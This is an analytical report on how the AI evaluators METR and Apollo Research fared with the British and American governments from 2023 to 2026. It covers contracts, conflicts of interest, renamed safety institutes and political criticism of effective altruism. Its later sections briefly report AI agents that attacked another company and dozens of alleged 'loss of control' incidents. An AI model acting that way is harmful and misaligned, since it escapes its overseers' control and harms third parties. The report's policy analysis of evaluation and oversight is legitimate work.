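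The table compares METR's and Apollo's standing with the federal government at the end of 2024 and in December 2026.

| Form of standing | Before 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | No federal money known | No federal money known |
| Partnership with the testing office | Both evaluators in the NIST consortium | METR still lists its membership; no confirmation that either evaluator accepted the 2026 terms; no separate agreement known |
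| Congress | No inquiry into METR or Apollo; Cruz questioned RAND | METR's president testified to a Republican-led subcommittee; no inquiry into METR known |
| Staff appointments | Christiano, founder of METR's parent organisation, led AI safety at the institute | No permanent director; the White House reportedly removed Burns over his past at Anthropic |
| Official policy | Biden's order required companies to report safety test results to the government | A voluntary accord commits six companies to outside auditors or evaluators, whom the companies choose |

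## What happened to the evaluators' standing in London

METR and Apollo Research started from a stronger position in London than they ever had in Washington. The British government announced both as partners in the autumn of 2023, months before they joined the American consortium, and its testing institute has since funded METR. Ministers later renamed the institute and narrowed its remit, much as the Trump administration did with its American counterpart. No minister is on record as citing effective altruism as the reason.

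### The Taskforce and its partners

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one researcher who had worked on the most advanced AI. On 7 September, when the body was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, Hogarth reported on his first 11 weeks (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By then he had recruited people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and was also drawing on expertise from outside organisations.

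Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since AI companies would otherwise be judging their own models. He listed ARC Evals, since renamed METR, first among his partners and cited its tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as a credential. His team and ARC Evals were to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before Sunak's international AI safety summit in November.

In its second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo and one other partner, bringing the total to 11. It had already been working with Apollo on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Earlier that month, Apollo Research had announced in *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that it had sent the government two policy proposals. Apollo was therefore advising on the future of an office that was also its partner. Critics objected that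 RAND had not been open about a similar double role in Washington, but Apollo publicised its advice.

At least four of the 11 partners had ties to Open Philanthropy. It had given grants to RAND, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo and the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. Hogarth did not mention these grants in either report, although they were relevant to his claim of neutrality. The other partners included cybersecurity firms, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was lending the Taskforce its two founders to design tests of AI's social effects.

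### Politico on Sunak's advisers

In September 2023, the month of Hogarth's first report, Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, later cited it in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. AI Now argued that talk of existential risk had often overshadowed the harms companies were already causing, and had drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws against them.

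Hogarth's reports lend some support to Clarke's headline. Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board while ARC Evals was a Taskforce partner. The board's vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an investor who was also helping Sunak prepare the summit. In June Clifford had warned that there were "two years to save the world" from AI, and The Times put the words on its front page. The online magazine Spiked mocked him for the warning that December in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023).

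But three of the board's seven original members were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They had their own reasons, unrelated to effective altruism, to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A fourth member was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. In October the Taskforce brought in Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, and it made societal harm one of the four subjects of its demonstrations at the summit.

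Loss of human control was another of the four. METR and Apollo worry most about this danger, and both had been working with the Taskforce. This is better evidence of influence than anything the critics documented about the Senate fellows, because it concerns what a government chose to show other governments. The influence came through technical work that the Taskforce had publicly announced, and it did not push social harms off the programme. The reports do not show whether the evaluators persuaded officials that the danger was serious or officials hired them because they already thought so.

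### Ian Hogarth's shares

Hogarth had a more direct financial conflict than anyone at METR is known to have had. He owned shares in Anthropic when the government asked him to lead the testing of advanced models. According to the notes to the government's press release on his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models or tools for making them safe.

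DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four of his investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, the AI safety start-up Conjecture, the AI security firm Lakera and the image-generation company Stability AI. He sold the first three at their June 2023 price, regardless of when the sale took place, so that he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies after his appointment. He also promised to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share what he learned in office with his outside businesses.

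These rules were strict, but they left some gaps. Hogarth kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He also remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund. He withdrew from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, but could apparently keep a small passive interest in them through a collective fund. DSIT did not publish a register of his interests until 18 October 2024, according to its page on the register. That was 16 months after he started, and until then outsiders had to take much of the arrangement on trust.

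Hogarth also sold his stake in the AI company Faculty, although DSIT had decided that the company fell outside the Taskforce's scope. The sale was prudent, because Faculty became a partner and paid supplier of the Taskforce. DSIT published the contract in *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) on 4 October 2023. DSIT has not given the date of the sale, so Hogarth may still have owned the shares when the Taskforce hired Faculty. If he did, his promise to stay out of the decision would have applied.

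None of these investments were connected to effective altruist philanthropy. Hogarth's case shows how a government can handle the kind of conflict of interest that critics see in METR. Such a conflict is easier to fix when the shares belong to the person in charge, who can sell them, than when they belong to a donor.

### From safety to security

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would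 study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". On 24 February ministers went further, claiming in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is only partly true. In 2023 the Taskforce made societal harm one of its four demonstration subjects and hired Chowdhury to evaluate AI's effects on society, but by 2025 ministers were assigning work on bias and discrimination to other DSIT programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

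METR and Apollo had more reason to care about loss of control, which the press release did not mention. Ten days later Kyle (2025) raised it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Citing the International AI Safety Report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain should not ignore this. Britain's renamed institute therefore dropped a subject that the critics of 2023 wanted governments to study and kept loss of control, which they thought had received too much attention. When the Trump administration refocused its own institute that June, it gave no comparable assurance about loss of control.

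Kyle mentioned neither effective altruism nor its donors in the announcement, the letter or the statement, and he did not criticise outside evaluators. Commentators also looked for other explanations:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, placed the change after Vice President Vance's criticism of AI safety at the Paris summit days earlier. Its president, Brad Carson, said in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that the title above the door might change but the work had to go on.
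- Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described a wider turn towards the new American priorities, which included Britain's refusal to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.
- eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the institute's original mandate.

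One of the critics, Heidy Khlaaf, had led the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits' 2023 collaboration with the Taskforce that became the institute, and was now chief AI scientist at AI Now. She warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that the institute might check military uses of AI only superficially and then approve them. She wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". When Kyle announced the institute's new name, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its model Claude in public services, so the institute was testing the products of a company that another part of the same department wanted to work with. The White House reportedly removed the head of the American testing office in 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic, whereas the British government had quoted Amodei in its press release.

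### What the institute pays for

The British institute buys tests and research from outside organisations, and its contracts show whether the renaming caused these groups to lose work. An outside team can write a set of tasks, such as hacking problems, and the institute can run them on models that companies have agreed to let it examine. The team may then never need to negotiate with the companies for access, and Daniel Kokotajlo and others think evaluators are weakest in those negotiations.

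At first the institute often awarded contracts without a competition. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) records an award of £155,011.76 to Apollo's sponsor, Rethink Priorities, a charity with roots in effective altruism. DSIT said that only Rethink could supply the service. It gave the same reason for hiring the Taskforce's partner Gryphon Scientific, in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024). In Washington, members of Congress had recently criticised NIST for planning to award research money without a competition. There is no record of MPs making the same complaint about the British awards.

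DSIT did not name Apollo in the Rethink award, but Apollo probably did the work, because it specialised in writing evaluations and was not a separate legal entity at the time. The contract also seems to have grown. Contracts Finder (2024), a government website, lists a contract with the same description, published on the same day, at £232,517.64, exactly one and a half times the award. The institute increased a contract with the firm Pattern Labs by the same proportion (Contracts Finder, 2024).

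| Supplier | Work | Date | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Tests of cyber abilities | 2023 | £406,100 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice | Early 2024 | £293,151 after an increase |
| Gryphon Scientific | Research for the safety programmes | January 2024 | £267,618 |
| Rethink Priorities | Sets of evaluation tasks | February 2024 | £155,012, probably raised to £232,518 |
| Not known | Running a fund for outside evaluations | October 2024 to March 2025 | £2.3 million |
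| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous abilities | July 2025 | £2.5 million at first, up to £5 million |
| SaferAI | Review of the institute's own risk assessment methods | October 2025 | £63,543 |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | After the renaming | £348,959 |

The largest award in the table went to Rethink's British arm four and a half months after the renaming. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists 18 bids this time, scored 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. Rethink, which had once depended partly on Open Philanthropy, won a government contract initially worth more than the $2.7 million grant critics had noted in 2023. DSIT did not say whether Apollo would do any of the work.

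The institute also kept hiring organisations that had been attacked in Washington or that worried about the same risks. RAND Europe won the infrastructure contract in the table, according to the procurement tracker Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*. It is part of the research group that Senator Cruz had questioned. In October 2025, DSIT's *Justification* (2025) recorded a payment to SaferAI, a Paris organisation, to review the institute's risk assessment methods. This is the only award in the table for an outside review of the institute itself.

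Payments to METR are harder to trace because METR does not say how much the institute has given it. METR describes its European income as a contract but does not describe the British money that way, so the British money was probably a grant. That would explain why METR is missing from the contract notices. METR's website uses the institute's current name but the American consortium's old one, which suggests that the British relationship is more active. The website does not describe what METR and the institute have done together in 2025 or 2026.

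Apollo's current relationship with the institute is even less clear. Apollo has been a separate company since January 2026, so any new contract should appear under its name, but none is publicly known. It may have lost the work, may be a subcontractor, or may prefer to work for AI companies. Little is publicly known about people moving between the institute and either evaluator. Christiano's seat on the Taskforce's board is the best-documented personal tie.

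The institute's support for research on controlling AI extends beyond evaluators. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* describes the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute runs it with other backers, including Amazon's cloud computing business and Schmidt Sciences, which also supports METR. A British government body is now organising work close to the kind Open Philanthropy paid for. Amazon's participation raises the more familiar worry about company money, because Amazon also builds AI models.

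METR and Apollo depend on the institute, and they could lose their place there even if no one objected to their donors or beliefs. The Taskforce had needed partners because the government had almost no staff of its own to do the testing. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute claimed to have built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. A team that size can do more of the testing itself.

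### Parliament and the press since 2024

The best-documented political attack on the institute's outside partners came from US Senator Ted Cruz, who complained in November 2024 about its conference with the Centre for the Governance of AI. No British minister, parliamentary committee or major newspaper is on record making a comparable complaint since Labour took office, either about the institute's work with METR and Apollo or about its links to effective altruism. Individual MPs may have raised these issues without attracting attention, but the subject has not become a public controversy as it did in Washington.

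British critics have concentrated on AI companies instead. The New Statesman (April 2026) traced Labour's enthusiasm for AI to a cabinet meeting in November 2024, at which the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence. In that account, the outsider who influenced ministers was an executive with products to sell, and they were struggling with budget cuts when he arrived.

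The dispute most like the American one concerned Clifford. He had become an AI adviser to the prime minister and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep the ARIA post. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the new job as a global lobbying role, called holding both posts "a clear conflict of interest", and asked the government how it would protect confidence in ARIA's independence.

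Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He said he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. ARIA was an Anthropic customer, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported, and officials had assessed the conflict and approved controls to manage it. Anthropic said he had taken no part in its commercial discussions with the agency. Onwurah's committee still had questions after he left.

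Five days after the resignation, Amodei named METR as his model inspector and the American campaign against its staff began. A British critic could have linked the two affairs, because Clifford had sat on the same government board as Christiano and ARIA was one of the backers of the institute's Alignment Project. But the conflict of interest Onwurah raised concerned a public official taking a job with a company that supplied his agency, not a donor's beliefs.

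## Whether the criticism or other causes moved the two governments

The campaign against METR's staff in September 2026 came too late to explain most of the changes the two governments had made. By then both had renamed their testing institutes, NIST had rewritten its terms for partners, and the White House had reportedly removed Collin Burns. If hostility to effective altruism contributed to any of these changes, it must have come from the earlier attacks on Open Philanthropy, RAND and the Senate fellows, which hardly concerned the evaluators.

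METR and Apollo have no known agreement with the US government's testing office, while the British institute has funded METR and kept hiring groups with similar donors. Yet METR and Apollo both gained work inside AI companies in the autumn of 2026, when criticism peaked. Several of six possible causes may have contributed to this pattern.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
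|---|---|---|
| The effective altruism label | Officials avoid people and groups with ties to the movement, whatever their work | Officials keep such people in post or keep paying such groups |
| The 2024 US election and the turn against regulation | Changes begin in January 2025 and hit Biden's other AI programmes as hard | Federal testing grows under Trump |
| Lobbying by AI investors and companies | Government testing weakens while investors hold office and recovers when they leave | Companies ask for more government testing |
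| Rivalry with China | Officials test Chinese models and avoid slowing American ones | Officials hold back American models |
| The quarrel with Anthropic | Trouble begins with the quarrel, and METR suffers more than Apollo | The evaluators' position stays the same as the quarrel heats and cools |
| The rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 | Demand rises after July for all kinds of evaluator | Demand was already rising before July |

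### Officials' own reasons

No official in either country is on record as refusing or ending work with an evaluator because of its donors or its staff's beliefs. The Defense Department's slogan attacked effective altruism but named no evaluator. The White House officials who complained to Curi objected to evaluators' closeness to AI companies. The clearest objection to the movement from inside either government came from the NIST staff who reportedly opposed Paul Christiano's appointment in 2024, but the Commerce Secretary appointed him anyway.

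This silence is weak evidence, because an official who never offers METR an agreement doesn't have to explain why. Officials' actions are more informative. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Christiano was still head of AI safety at CAISI in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half into Trump's term. He had founded METR's parent organisation and had once shared a house with Amodei, so a purge of effective altruists should have removed him early. The White House removed Burns, who had recently worked at Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, because a director attracts more attention than a head of department and the White House may not have noticed Christiano.

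Hostility to the movement had reached the White House by late September 2026. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump that was circulating there that week. The adviser accused effective altruists of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families", a jibe at the movement's concern for animal welfare. The main target was Amodei. The following week Trump presented the accord on outside evaluators, which Anthropic and five other companies signed, so any effect the memo had on policy towards evaluators is hard to see.

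### The election, the investors and China

The timing fits the 2024 election better than it fits criticism of the evaluators' links to effective altruism. The US AI Safety Institute's troubles began within weeks of Trump's return, as part of cuts across the government, and NIST's new terms removed work on fairness as well as safety. Groups that studied biased algorithms had no particular link to effective altruism, but they lost more than METR did.

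But the administration did not abandon testing. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements that let the government examine models before their release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the companies were Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and CAISI also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the administration's priorities. The turn against regulation therefore explains the change of name and the early cuts better than it explains the absence of METR and Apollo, since officials who wanted more testing could have asked those two groups to help.

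David Sacks, a venture capitalist, is the obvious channel for investors' influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June 2026 he had left his White House post for a presidential advisory council, and that Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's AI advisers, was about to leave. If the two men had been holding the testing office back, it should have done better without them, but that same month the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Their departure is an imperfect test, however, because Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was reportedly continuing their work, and Transformer still counted Sacks among the people with influence with the president.

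AI companies also wanted different things. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the testing office more money and support, which a company trying to escape government tests would be unlikely to do. Lobbying better explains the form of the White House accord, under which companies choose their own evaluators and no law applies. But nobody has produced evidence that an investor or company asked officials to keep METR out.

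Rivalry with China helps explain what CAISI worked on. According to NDTV, it published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, in June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security, which suggests that officials cared about more than staying ahead of China. Competition with China also gives US officials a reason to want more skilled evaluators, because officials need to know how far each country's models have come, but it doesn't explain why they would choose one evaluator over another.

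### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the administration is the best explanation for Burns's removal, which Transformer attributed partly to dislike of the company. Some of that dislike was personal. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials advised against it because, as a senior official told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

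Anthropic's quarrel with the administration explains METR's position less well, because METR already had no known agreement with the testing office in 2025, before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* described tensions as easing after Amodei visited the White House, but by September Trump's allies were attacking Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". METR's formal position in Washington did not visibly change with either shift.

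Critics have accused METR, but not Apollo, of being close to Anthropic, yet neither evaluator has a known agreement with the testing office. This is more likely due to something that affects both than to a grudge against Anthropic.

The quarrel may still have mattered informally. METR is the evaluator Amodei named, so an official who distrusts Anthropic has a reason to hesitate before recommending METR. A decision not to recommend it might leave no record.

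### The incidents of summer 2026

In early October CNBC wrote that independent evaluators had occupied "a relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry two months earlier. The attack on Hugging Face had since made their work urgent. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting standards for the field. In California, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators.

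Some of this demand predated the July attack. California legislators had written testing requirements into bills the year before, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the state assembly, said that lawmakers had been moving towards a consensus on testing for several years. By August, METR had been gathering its $71 million in commitments for six months, so much of that money probably came before the attack. Axios had also described the White House's turn towards testing in May, when officials were worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector.

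The incidents nevertheless explain the companies' behaviour well. OpenAI needed credible outsiders after its agents had attacked another company, and it hired METR and Apollo despite the campaign against METR. It was still under pressure when it announced the agreements in November. California had just sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro.

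The federal testing office benefited much less. In August members of Congress asked why the office had stopped publishing, but in November it still had no permanent head. The incidents strengthened the evaluators' position with companies and state governments but did little for it inside the executive branch.

### Britain as a comparison

Donors close to effective altruism funded evaluators in both Britain and the United States, but the British institute kept working with groups they had supported. RAND Europe and the British arm of Rethink Priorities, both with past ties to Open Philanthropy, won contracts after ministers renamed the institute. If such funding in itself disqualified an organisation, the UK government should have dropped these groups too.

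The comparison with Britain is limited because British politicians never made effective altruism a public issue. The British case shows that officials can tolerate these donors when nobody in power is attacking them, but not what officials do once ministers denounce the movement.

Money is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer, while the Associated Press puts the budget ratio at about eight to one. With $10 million a year, CAISI has little to spend on outside evaluators, whoever funds them. The British institute also has more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

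The two countries also have different interests. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so an embarrassing test result is more likely to hurt an American company than a British one. That gives the US government a reason to do evaluations itself or leave them to the companies, even if it has no objection to METR's donors.

### Commercial evaluators and groups with the same donors

The US institute's choice of Scale AI is the strongest evidence that the effective altruist label had an effect. In February 2025 the institute made Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. METR had been testing advanced models for two years by then but received no such role.

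Hostility to effective altruism is an unlikely reason, however, because the institute announced the agreement about three weeks after Trump took office, and its staff had probably negotiated much of it under Biden. The institute apparently chose a commercial company while Christiano was in charge of AI safety, before the new administration could have changed its preferences.

Subject matter does not fully explain the choice either. Scale's later chemistry benchmark suited the Trump administration, but the areas Scale announced in 2025 were mathematics, reasoning and coding, and METR also measures coding. Unlike METR, Scale offered a testing service, promising that developers of any size could test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with safety institutes around the world. The Defense Department had already hired Scale in 2024 to work out how to test its language models. An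 agency with few staff could reasonably prefer a supplier that handles many customers to a research group that studies a few models in depth.

Scale AI has since argued that Washington relies too much on AI companies to assess the risks of their own models. METR makes much the same argument, though Scale would also expect to sell the government a solution.

In March 2026, under Trump, the testing office also signed a research agreement with a nonprofit, OpenMined, which makes software for running evaluations on confidential data (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The agreement was a CRADA, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but not cash. METR could sign one without becoming a federal contractor. Nonprofit status was clearly no bar, so either officials had some other objection to METR and Apollo or the two evaluators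 never proposed such an agreement.

Two other commercial evaluators are weaker evidence of government preferences. According to CNBC, Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. METR also attracted more money in those months, so the effective altruist label did not keep donors away from it. Anthropic itself chose and paid the Accenture evaluators who work inside the company, so their position there is not evidence of what either government prefers.

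Groups with money from Open Philanthropy have fared very differently from one another:

- RAND suffered more political criticism than METR did before 2026, yet it still gets more than half its money from the federal government.
- Rethink Priorities won contracts from the British institute both before and after the renaming.
- Apollo, which Rethink Priorities once sponsored, has no publicly known government contract in its own name.

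RAND has advised the American government for decades, which a young evaluator can't match. Its experience suggests that an established relationship with federal agencies can outweigh the effective altruist label. Business strategy may explain the difference between Apollo and Rethink Priorities, because Apollo has turned towards paying clients in the AI industry.

### How the criticised groups adapted

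Organisations that thought the label was hurting them might try to shed it. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a month after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. It said it had begun mainly by directing Moskovitz and Tuna's money and now wanted to help many other donors give through shared funds. The timing is consistent with a political motive, but the organisation gave none and was already managing other donors' money. The change did little to stop the criticism. Within about a year Bak-Coleman was parodying the new name in his comparison with oil companies.

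METR's rule against gifts from AI company employees is a clearer response to doubts about independence, though not necessarily to the September campaign. The rule addresses the complaint that evaluators are too close to AI companies, but not the complaint that they are too close to effective altruism, since METR still lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview among its supporters. If METR believed it was losing government work because of these donors, it evidently did not consider that reason enough to give up their money.

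Evaluators have also changed how they present themselves. In Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Chris Painter, METR's president, uses the language of emergency planning, calling METR "humanity's preparedness team", and says it is accountable to the public. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators proposed a model that Bak-Coleman traced to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

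The forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to support the claim of independence with rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that it leaves large gaps because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagined an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from a company while still assessing it, and who writes a favourable review to protect both the offer and his chance of being invited back. AEF-1 does not take effective altruism's ideas into account, and its gaps would be just as serious if no donor had any connection to the movement.

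These changes show that the groups care about their reputation, which matters to donors, recruits and AI companies as well as governments. Anthropic has also distanced itself from effective altruism. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, but Trump's allies still centred their memo on her and her brother a year later.

### Records that could settle the question

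The best evidence would be the testing office's files on evaluators it considered as partners. They should contain any proposals from METR and Apollo, the staff's assessments of them, and any messages from the Commerce Department or the White House. The signed agreements would show whether the office asked Scale or OpenMined about their donors. Public information about these arrangements has become harder to find. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why.

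Journalists can request such files under the Freedom of Information Act, as the Washington Examiner did to obtain documents on the staff Jason Matheny hired under Biden. But agencies may withhold internal deliberations, which are most likely to contain the real reason for a refusal. White House papers are generally unavailable until years after a president leaves office. Congress could ask for both sooner, and could ask Burns and Christiano to testify about how the office chose its partners.

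NIST also has the list of organisations that accepted its consortium's new terms in 2026. The list would show whether METR and Apollo are still members, though an evaluator could be absent because it lost interest.

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has the scores for all 18 bids for the contract that Rethink Priorities won, and it should have the paperwork for the institute's funding of METR. These files would show whether assessors considered a bidder's donors, and whether Apollo bid for work and lost. They might also show that Apollo stopped applying.

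An email rejecting METR because of its donors would be the first direct evidence that the effective altruism label had lost an evaluator government work. An email that mentioned Anthropic instead would suggest that the quarrel with that company was the cause. If the files contain no proposal from METR or Apollo, officials may never have had one to reject.
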